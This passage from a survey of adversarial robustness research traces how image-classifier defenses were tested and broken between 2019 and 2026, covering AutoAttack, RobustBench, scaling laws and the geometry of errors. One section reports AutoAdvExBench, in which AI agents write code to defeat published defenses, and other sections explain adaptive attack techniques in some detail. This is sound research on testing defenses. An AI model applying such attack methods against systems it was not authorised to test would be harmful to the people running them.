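Certification programs can also contain ordinary programming errors. Talluri describes SoundnessBench, a benchmark that He and coauthors used to find bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

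## 2019 to 2026: stricter testing, and defenses that still failed

Certified defenses cover only small changes or greatly reduce accuracy, so most developers still measure robustness by attacking their own classifier. The failures of 2017 and 2018 had shown how unreliable such tests can be. From 2019, researchers improved the tests, first with written guidelines and then with a standard set of attacks and a public leaderboard, but published defenses kept failing.

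### A checklist for testing defenses

Carlini and colleagues published their guide to testing defenses in February 2019. Carlini and his co-author Athalye had broken many defenses. The other contributors included Papernot, whose defensive distillation had failed, and Mądry, whose adversarial training had held up under attack.

Their main advice is that developers who have finished a defense should try as hard as they can to break it. Running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them to earlier defenses. Developers have to work out why the attacks fail on the new defense and change them accordingly.

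The guide also has a long checklist. Some items repeat warning signs from the 2018 study of ICLR defenses, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step one. Others check whether the attack itself worked properly:

- Doubling the number of steps should not lower accuracy any further. If it does, the attack stopped too early.
- Attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that don't, on almost every single image as well as on average.
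- White-box attacks should beat adversarial examples transferred from another network.
- A new attack should work on defenses that other researchers have already broken.

If an attack that uses less information does better, the white-box attack is missing adversarial examples.

The guide also recommends that developers combine attacks image by image. Suppose a classifier gets 100 images right, one attack fools it on images 1 to 40, and another fools it on images 41 to 80. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image reduces it to 20%.

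Carlini and colleagues warned against following the list mindlessly. They thought some completely ineffective defenses would pass every item, while Mądry's defense, one of the strongest known, did not.

### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

Researchers quickly adopted the advice to use adaptive attacks. Almost no defense papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported these figures in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and checked whether the new tests had worked. They picked 13 defenses from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and broke them all.

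They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas and reported every result, so they did not pick out the failures afterwards. But 13 hand-picked defenses are not a random sample, and the study can't tell us what share of all published defenses would fail. It did not reduce every classifier to zero either. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defense | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
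|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Classifier checked by adversarially trained detectors | 30% | 11% |
| Adversarially trained detectors used as a classifier | 55% | 37% |

k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) blocks gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network it keeps only the largest outputs, 10% of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs survive, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient at one point says nothing about the next. Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients at 20,000 random points around the image and followed the average, which smooths out the jumps.

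A network of the same type keeps more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding k-WTA made it far worse. ME-Net, which hides random parts of the image and fills them in before classification, also made the network worse, but by less. As with thermometer encoding, the added defense had weakened the attack used in training, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks.

Another defense compared a network's logits with and without added noise and rejected an image if they differed too much. PGD tends to produce adversarial examples with unusually high confidence, and Carlini and Wagner's attack tends to produce ones so close to the class boundary that noise pushes them back across. This detector caught both kinds, but an attacker can avoid producing either. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image from another class and searched for a perturbation that gave the attacked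 image the same logits as the ordinary one. The developers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%, but the detector caught 17% of the new adversarial examples, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

The developers of the adversarially trained detectors "seemed to have done everything right", and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defense to survive. It has one detector for each class and accepts the classifier's answer only if that class's detector agrees. The developers' own adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the detector scores of the wrong classes in general. This wasted part of the attack's perturbation budget, because only the detector for the class the classifier has chosen matters. An attack that targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

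Another detector had a problem in its code. It counted how many PGD steps it took to change an image's label, but its version of PGD left out the sign operation that gives every step the same size, so the step size depended on the size of the gradient. The cross-entropy gradient is tiny when the network is confident, so the attack barely changed the image. It succeeded 8.5% of the time at one budget, while the same search with a different loss succeeded more than 32% of the time. The two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other, so Tramèr and colleagues read the code to explain the gap. The developers told them they had left out the sign operation intentionally.

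One randomized classifier misclassified the same unaltered image in 5% to 10% of attempts, so an attacker could keep submitting it until the classifier got it wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defenses' developers had used. The developers of 12 of the 13 defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group did not reply. Because no single attack would have broken all 13, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

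### AutoAttack

A month later, Croce and Hein published an automated test. They had found that even developers who tried to follow the 2019 guide could get a test wrong, and they blamed the hand-tuning that each new defense required. Their AutoAttack runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every classifier:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size.
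2. Auto-PGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the classifier's scores, not its gradients, and gets 5,000 tries per image.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

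Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout, and a poorly chosen one can make a weak defense look strong. Auto-PGD starts with a large step size, 16/255 when the perturbation budget is 8/255. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

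The new loss fixes the scaling problem that made defensive distillation look robust. In its simplest form it is

−(logit of the correct class − highest other logit) ÷ (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Suppose the three highest logits are 10, 8 and 4, and the classifier is right. The loss is −2/6, or about −0.33. If a defense multiplies all the logits by 100, the loss is −200/600, which is the same number.

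For 48 of the 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported. For the other network, its figure was 0.03 points higher, and the developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine results for randomized classifiers, using attacks that averaged over the randomness. The accuracy fell in all nine cases, and by more than ten points in seven of them.

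The attacks can fail badly when run alone. One network kept 89.48% accuracy against the first attack and 0.00% against the second, so a developer who ran only the first would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness. FAB found no adversarial examples for a k-WTA network, while Square Attack cut its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. Their advice is therefore consistent with the study of 13 defenses. A fixed test can quickly show that a defense is broken, but a developer still needs an adaptive attack to argue that the defense works.

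### RobustBench's rules and corrections

A leaderboard needs scores that people can compare, and adaptive attacks differ from one defense to the next. When Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench in October 2020, they chose AutoAttack as the standard test and excluded three kinds of classifier on which it might be unreliable:

- classifiers whose input gradients are zero, for example because they round the image first
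- classifiers with random components
- classifiers that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image

All three can make attacks fail without making the classifier more robust. But the rules could also exclude a defense that works, since some useful methods, such as randomized smoothing, rely on randomness. Croce and colleagues accepted this drawback because they cared more about reliable scores than about including every defense. They offered to drop the rules once someone develops a reliable standard test for these classifiers.

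Each entry needs a public paper, and its developers must submit the trained network so that the organizers can run AutoAttack themselves. The organizers may temporarily list a score without the network, but they mark it as unverified.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so the organizers invite outsiders to send in stronger attacks. The leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest accuracy anyone has measured. These are three corrections from RobustBench as it stood in April 2026:

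| Defense | AutoAttack | Best known attack | What lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD combined with BPDA |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Adversarial examples from the network it was built on |
| k-WTA | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts |

MeanSparse adds an operation to a network that someone else has already trained for robustness. Judged by AutoAttack alone, it would lead the leaderboard, 1.57 points ahead of the original network, but under the stronger attack it falls 0.61 points behind. Stable Neural ODE shows the same reversal. Its apparent gain of almost five points over the network it extends, which scores 66.56%, became a loss of more than two. The additions had mostly made adversarial examples harder for AutoAttack to find, and the robustness came from the underlying networks.

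The k-WTA developers had reported 52.4% for the network in the table. The 0.16% in the earlier study is for a different k-WTA network. AutoAttack had revealed most of the problem, and the case gave the organizers the idea for a warning flag. AutoAttack now warns users if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, which is a sign of gradient masking. The leaderboard flags k-WTA and Stable Neural ODE but not MeanSparse, so a defense without a flag may still have an inflated score.

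Extra attacks have made little difference to the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks. Where the leaderboard lists a lower score, the difference is at most 0.13 points.

### AI agents as attackers

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. The count includes nine from a 2022 study of defenses that adapt while in use, and AI-Guardian, which Carlini broke in 2023 with help from a language model. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still described the field as a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defenses and others break them with adaptive attacks.

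Breaking a defense takes an expert's time, and *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether an AI agent can do it instead. The agent receives the defense's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that attacks the images within the usual budget. The attack succeeds if accuracy falls below half its original value. The benchmark has 51 real implementations of published defenses and 24 exercises from a self-study course, which are known defenses rewritten to be easy to analyze.

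In the version from March 2025, an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%) but only about 13% of the real defenses. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 exercises (54%) and 11 of the 51 real defenses (21%). These models are now far out of date, so the scores are a baseline for comparison and not a limit on what agents can do.

The agents failed mostly at programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22. It made a one-step attack work on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. When gradient masking was the obstacle, the agent never found the right fix. Giving it the paper that described the defense, or a published attack on that defense,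 did not help.

An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. At that price, a conference could have an agent try to break every submitted defense. This would automate part of what Tramèr and colleagues said nobody could automate, because an agent can study each defense and adapt its attack, which a fixed program like AutoAttack can't do. A failed attempt would still be little evidence that a defense works. Successful attacks on the benchmark also need checking, because some of its programs may be simplified or badly tuned versions of the original defenses.

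### Testing a record claim from 2026

In September 2026, a new kind of network appeared to beat the top network on the RobustBench leaderboard without any adversarial training. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu et al., 2026) reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 73.71% for the top network. The new network took 358 times less computation to train.

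Their method, oscillatory predictive learning, replaces ordinary units with oscillators, which are small rotating vectors that pull their neighbors toward a common direction. A disturbance that affects only a few oscillators may therefore not spread. Before the network learns the class labels, it learns to predict one altered view of an image from another.

The oscillators start in random positions, which rules this version out for RobustBench. Habibi and colleagues used the variant of AutoAttack for randomized classifiers. It has only the two Auto-PGD attacks, and they set it to average each gradient over 20 random draws. They also ran several other attacks:

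| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack for randomized classifiers | 76.63% |
| PGD with 100 steps | 76.10% |
| Adversarial examples transferred from a ResNet-50 network | 70.59% |

The Square Attack result is reassuring, because the attack without gradients does worse than the attacks with them. The last row is a warning sign under the 2019 checklist, because an attacker with no access to the network's internals did six points better than one with full access. The white-box attacks must therefore have missed adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding had shown the same sign before it was broken in 2018. The gap is also much larger than the 0.76-point spread among the five networks that Habibi and colleagues trained.

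On this evidence, the network's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, below the existing record. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the 76.63% figure is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it.

Several further tests would show how much of the robustness is real. The simplest is to count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, which can lower the figure but not raise it. PGD was still gaining slightly between 50 and 100 steps, so it should run until it stops improving. Transfer attacks usually work better between similar networks, so a second oscillator network without the random start would be a closer substitute than the ResNet-50. Averaging over many points around the image, which defeated k-WTA, is also worth trying. The developers could also run the full AutoAttack on a version without randomness, which would make the score easier to compare with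 the leaderboard.

The result also depends on the number of dimensions in which each oscillator rotates. When Habibi and colleagues increased it from two to four, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They suggest that the extra dimensions let perturbations get around the pull between neighbors, but they have no theory that predicts which settings will be robust.

They compare their network with two defenses based on diffusion purification, which cleans the picture with an image generator before classifying it. Those defenses scored 71.29% and 70.47% under the same variant of AutoAttack. But if the attack misses adversarial examples for all three defenses, all three scores are too high.

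### Why peer review missed the errors

All 13 defenses in the 2020 study had passed peer review at leading conferences. One reason is that a weak attack produces the same high accuracy figure as a strong defense. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the paper on the detector that compared logits with and without noise, partly because the paper reported little besides detection rates.

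Other errors were visible only in the code. A reviewer who reads that the developers used PGD has no reason to suspect a missing sign operation. Even public code is often hard to use. For *AutoAdvExBench*, researchers selected 211 varied defenses with published code and could get only 46 to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. In the 2018 study of ICLR defenses, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them, which is more time than most reviewers can spend on one paper.

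Researchers also don't usually count breaking one defense as a contribution, as *AutoAdvExBench* notes, so attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen at once. A faulty defense can therefore go unrefuted until someone collects enough others to break in the same paper.

Developers had trouble learning from those attack papers, too. Tramèr and colleagues saw many developers test their defenses with an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one. They suspected this was partly because attack papers usually describe only the final, successful attack, so their own paper includes their first guesses and failed attempts.

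Still, reviewers could have caught some of the errors from the papers alone. The erratic randomized classifier kept some accuracy on MNIST digits even at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image into the same flat gray. No classifier can recognize digits in identical gray squares, so the attack must have failed. ICLR accepted the k-WTA paper even though it described a defense designed to make gradients useless, which the ICLR study had identified as a flaw two years earlier. The paper's tests also left out attacks that query the defended network directly without using gradients.

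Researchers who know that earlier tests were too weak don't always use stronger ones. In their 2026 paper on Lipschitz training, Khan and colleagues cite Croce and Hein's finding that AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of 48 out of 49 networks, but they test their own classifiers with the one-step attack from 2014, Carlini and Wagner's attack from 2016 and PGD from 2017.

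## 2019 to 2026: robust accuracy rises, then slows

AutoAttack scores networks from every year with the same attacks, so researchers can follow progress since 2017 on a single scale. These are the main steps in the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255, from the RobustBench leaderboard:

| Date | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
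| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabeled photos | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Outside photos | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

WideResNet is a standard network design. The first number in its name gives the network's depth in layers, and the second gives its width. For comparison, the best ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.50%.

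The record for robust accuracy rose by 21.8 points in the 3.3 years to October 2020, about 6.5 points a year. In the next 3.5 years it rose by 7.8 points, about 2.2 a year. The slowdown looks milder when measured by the proportional fall in errors. The share of test images that the record-holding network got wrong under attack fell from 56% to 34% in the first period, a 39% reduction, and then to 26% in the second, a 23% reduction.

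Some of the early gains were also easy to get. Early stopping and a larger network raise the robust accuracy of plain PGD training to 53.42%, accounting for about nine of the first 22 points gained.

### More images and larger networks

Most of the other gains came from additional training images. In 2018, Schmidt and coauthors had given a theoretical reason to expect this. They studied an artificial task in which one class has a hidden pattern of +1s and −1s, and the other has the same pattern with all the signs reversed. Each example is its class's pattern plus random noise. They proved that one training example can be enough for high clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each example.

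To see why, suppose each example has 10,000 values, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the attacker may change every value by 0.5. A simple classifier uses one training example as its weights. It multiplies each value of a new example by the matching weight and adds up the products. For a new example of the same class, the sum is about 10,000 on average. Noise typically moves the sum by about 2,550, so it is rarely negative and the classifier is almost always right.

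The attacker shifts every value in the harmful direction, which lowers the sum by 0.5 times the total size of the weights. The weights are mostly noise, which mostly cancels out on ordinary inputs but adds up under this attack. Their average size is about 4.1, so the sum falls by about 20,000 and the answer flips. If the classifier instead averages 25 training examples, the noise shrinks from 5 to 1 and the average size of the weights falls to about 1.2. The attack then lowers the sum by only about 5,800, and the answer stays the same.

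CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. For the 2019 record, Carmon and coauthors added 500,000 unlabeled photos from a larger collection, used an ordinary classifier to predict their labels, and then ran adversarial training on all the images. The October 2020 record, from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), also used outside photos. In the same paper, a network of the same design trained without them reached 57.14% robust accuracy, compared with 65.87% with them.

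From 2021, developers replaced the outside photos with synthetic images from generative models. These are four of the leaderboard's results for WideResNet-70-16 without any outside photos:

| Year | Synthetic images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 1 million | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million, from a better diffusion model | 70.69% |

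Other details of the training changed too, so the images may not account for all of the gain. But progress without them almost stopped. The leaderboard's best network trained without outside photos or synthetic images dates from 2024 and reaches 58.09%, less than one percentage point above the 2020 result.

Synthetic images probably help by reducing robust overfitting, even when the generator learns from the same 50,000 photos as the classifier. With a steady supply of new images, the classifier gains less from memorizing them. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call training on diffusion-generated images arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far.

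An experiment by Wu, Song and colleagues in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits this explanation. They trained a vision transformer, a network design that usually needs a lot of data, on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Its accuracy under PGD was 56.85% with only the real CIFAR-10 images, 73.77% with 90% synthetic images, and 73.56% with synthetic images alone.

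Larger networks helped as well. The leaderboard lists four networks from one 2021 paper, all trained with a million synthetic images. Robust accuracy was 56.66% for a small 18-layer network, 60.73% for WideResNet-28-10 and 64.20% for WideResNet-70-16. The even deeper WideResNet-106-16 added only 0.38 percentage points.

These differences make the leaderboard a poor guide to which training method is best. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast training methods, points out that entries differ in design, computing budget and use of synthetic images all at once. It also cites evidence that very large synthetic datasets can inflate robustness estimates.

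### What scaling laws predict

If more images and larger networks raise robust accuracy, enough of both might solve the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs and used to predict the results of larger ones. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality.

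They measured quality by FID, a score for how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. A score of 0 means no difference, and their generators ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, their main formula for the loss is equivalent to

loss = A / N^α + B · (1 + FID)^q / D^β + E · (1 + FID)^p

The other letters are constants chosen to fit the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third depends only on the quality of the images, so it sets a floor that more computing can't lower. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the floor at 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect images. The formula also predicted the results for two sets of images left out of the fit, but it fitted badly when they included the worst generator.

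The fit implied that the 2023 record network was too large for the number of images it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network with less than a third as many parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 network. With more computing, they then set the record of 73.71%. That network trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, and took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

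Robust accuracy is predicted to level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations, up to a billion times the computing used to set the record. That many operations would take 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time about 3,000 years.

The 10^30 figure is imprecise because it extends the curve almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, and a small error in the fitted exponents would change it greatly. It also assumes today's training method and WideResNets. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the way forward is better algorithms and network designs, since scaling alone would take too much computing. A shorter-range prediction is safer. Returns are already falling, and another gain as large as the one before 2020 would need far more than a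 few times the computing.

### Attacked images that people also get wrong

A ceiling of 90% could result from a flaw in the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the images. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, classified the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the originals.

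The people got about 64% of the attacked pictures right on average, and GPT-4 got 44% right. If the people had classified all the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full test would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

Some of the attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. For example, the attack might have made a horse look like a dog. The rest were too unclear to recognize.

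The benchmark is partly unsolvable as posed. The small-norm rule assumes that a change within the budget can't alter the true label, but on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to do so. If a picture of a horse is changed so much that people no longer see a horse, the benchmark still counts "horse" as correct. A classifier that agrees with people would be marked wrong on that picture, so scoring 100% would require giving some answers that people consider wrong.

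After the attack, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, no longer fit their label, so the usual summary of about 10% is a little too strong. The 10% figure is the human error rate, which includes some errors unrelated to the attack. Accuracy on the originals was 25% higher, but the raters were still wrong on more than a tenth of them. The sample of raters was also very small, with three people from the research team.

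On the other hand, the true ceiling could be lower than 90%. The attack targeted the network and fooled people only as a side effect, so an attack designed to fool people could presumably find more pictures that they misread. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which images made to attack robust networks fooled people more easily than images made to attack ordinary ones. The share of invalid pictures may therefore grow as networks become more robust.

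Only a minority of the pictures the network got wrong were invalid, and the other 1,902 were valid. When the team removed the invalid pictures from the test, the network's accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated accuracy for people rose to 96.46%, which still left a 17-point gap.

### ImageNet

Robust accuracy on ImageNet started lower. In 2020 the best result of Rice and colleagues at 4/255 was 37.3%, measured with PGD. By 2023 the best network had reached 59.6% under AutoAttack, with 78.9% clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) then raised robust accuracy to 71.0% and clean accuracy to 83.9%.

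Their largest network has about a billion parameters, five times as many as the previous best network. They trained it on DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.3 billion web images with captions instead of class labels. Training therefore rewards the network for matching each attacked image with its own caption rather than another image's.

To reduce the computing this required, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on images shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with a weak two-step attack. The network then trained briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. Training took about 12 times as much computing as the previous best network, and they estimate it would have taken about 250 times as much without the shortcuts.

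In their smaller experiments, increasing the network's size helped more when it had more data and longer training. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, moving from a large transformer to a huge one raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.2 points, from 54.7% to 54.9%. With another 13 million images and longer training, the same move raised it by 2.2 points, from 58.3% to 60.5%. The greater variety of images helped even without longer training, as adding the 13 million images while keeping the number of training steps fixed raised the large transformer's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1%.

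Some of the robustness carried over to other norms, which had often not happened with earlier adversarial training. The billion-parameter network was trained only against l-infinity changes, but it kept 70.4% accuracy against l2 changes of up to 2 and 46.7% against l1 changes of up to 75. Both figures are about 13 or 14 points above the previous best for networks trained this way.

Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were running out at a billion images. The CIFAR-10 scaling laws don't contradict this, since they concern much smaller images, different networks and twice the l-infinity budget. But the jump came from a large increase in scale, and a similar increase would now have to start from a billion parameters and a billion images. The 71.0% from 2024 still appears to be the highest published figure.

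High robust accuracy doesn't mean that a network sorts images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet classifiers with robust accuracies from 42.2% to 62.3%. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the four confidently disagreed, one classifying a picture as a lion, for example, and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures where it was one of the two that disagreed.

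That result is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because the average had to be 50%. Whenever two classifiers give opposite answers to a question with two options, exactly one of them matches the person. The test did show that none of the four was clearly better than the rest. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

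### The loss of clean accuracy

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel measured the loss of clean accuracy for all 186 robust networks in four RobustBench rankings. CIFAR-100, which one ranking uses, has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The table gives the average loss in percentage points:

| Ranking | Compared with the best ordinary network | Compared with an ordinary network of the same or similar design | Ten most robust networks, compared with the best ordinary one |
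|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The middle column is the fairest measure of how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have more modern designs. It is also the least certain, because in about half the cases Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact design and used the figure for a related design.

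CIFAR-10 results make the field look more successful than it is. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the top robust network has 75.13% clean accuracy and only 44.78% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary network reaches 96.08% clean accuracy.

The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. In the CIFAR-10 record, clean accuracy rose from 87.14% to 93.68% while robust accuracy also rose. In the TRADES experiments of 2019, a higher weight on robustness always lowered clean accuracy, but those experiments kept the data fixed. More data can improve both clean and robust accuracy.

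With enough data, weighting robustness more heavily in training may not increase it. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with 50 million synthetic images and different TRADES robustness weights. A weight of 3 gave 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy. Doubling it to 6 lowered both, to 93.07% and 70.69%.

### Whether progress or submissions stopped

The newest CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's July 2026 catalog dates from 2024, as does the newest on the leaderboard as of April 2026. Taken at face value, these dates mean the record has not changed for two years.

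Researchers did publish better results in that time. At the AAAI conference in 2025, Wu and colleagues presented a larger transformer that reached 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It is not on the leaderboard. They reported a gain of 3.9 points over a 2023 network at 71.07%, but the gain over the 73.71% record is 1.26 points.

The ImageNet ranking has a larger omission. Its top entry in Bunzel's catalog has 62.12% robust accuracy, almost nine points below the 71.0% that Wang and colleagues published in 2024. Even the 62.12% may be too high, because it comes from a network with the MeanSparse add-on and Bunzel uses only AutoAttack scores, which overstated the robustness of a MeanSparse network on CIFAR-10.

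In February 2026, Huang and colleagues reported a new way to use diffusion models in training robust classifiers. Besides training a classifier on synthetic images, they push its internal representation of each attacked image toward the diffusion model's representation of the same picture. They chose the diffusion model because its representations are already somewhat robust to small changes. The method raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

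So submissions to the leaderboard stopped, but progress on CIFAR-10 continued slowly. Robust accuracy rose 1.26 points between mid-2024 and early 2025, roughly the pace since 2020. The higher figure of 76.63% from September 2026 doesn't change this, because transferred adversarial examples cut that network's accuracy to 70.59%. After 2024, the leaderboard therefore understates the pace of the field, slightly on CIFAR-10 and greatly on ImageNet.

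## 2018 to 2026: explanations of why the weakness persists

Researchers still disagree about why classifiers are so hard to make robust. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists.
- A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
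- The data would be enough, but the computation would take impossibly long.
- Nobody has found the right training method yet.

How long a fix might take depends partly on whether a robust classifier can exist. If none can, more work won't help, but if only the training method is missing, someone could find it at any time. The linearity argument of 2014 doesn't settle whether one can exist, because it explains only how small changes add up in one kind of model, and another kind might avoid the problem.

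### Errors are never far away in high dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task simple enough to analyze exactly. A network had to identify which of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point in 500-dimensional space lay on. After training on 50 million points, a small network made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a version of PGD that moved only along the sphere, so that the right answer could not change, still found errors. The nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

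On these spheres, every classifier that makes some errors has the same problem. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point we choose as the pole. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong and all its errors form a cap around one pole, which is the arrangement that keeps them farthest from everything else. The edge of the cap is then only about

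Φ⁻¹(0.99) / √500 = 2.33 / 22.4 ≈ 0.10

from the equator, so a typical point is about 0.10 from an error. To double that distance, the classifier's error rate would have to fall from 1% to about two in a million.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. It classifies every point correctly only if the lengths of all 500 axes are within a certain range. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, yet 325 of the axes were out of range. The errors from these axes cancel out on a typical point, but an attacker looks for a point where they don't. With 50 million training points, all 500 axes were in range and the network had no adversarial examples.

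A robust classifier for the spheres exists, and a suitable network can learn it. Bubeck and colleagues point out that the classifier only needs to measure the distance from the center.

The theorem also fits photographs and digits poorly. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and has an average l2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had its nearest errors only 1.3 away, so geometry alone would allow far more robustness. Adversarial training also makes networks far more robust even though it increases their ordinary errors. Gilmer and colleagues write that if a similar theorem held for real images, defense would still be possible but would require classifiers with fewer ordinary errors.

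Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. It depends on how concentrated a class is. Let U be the highest density of the class's images, compared with images spread evenly over all possible pixel values. For any classifier, and any class to which it assigns at most half of all possible images, a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an l2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

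1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

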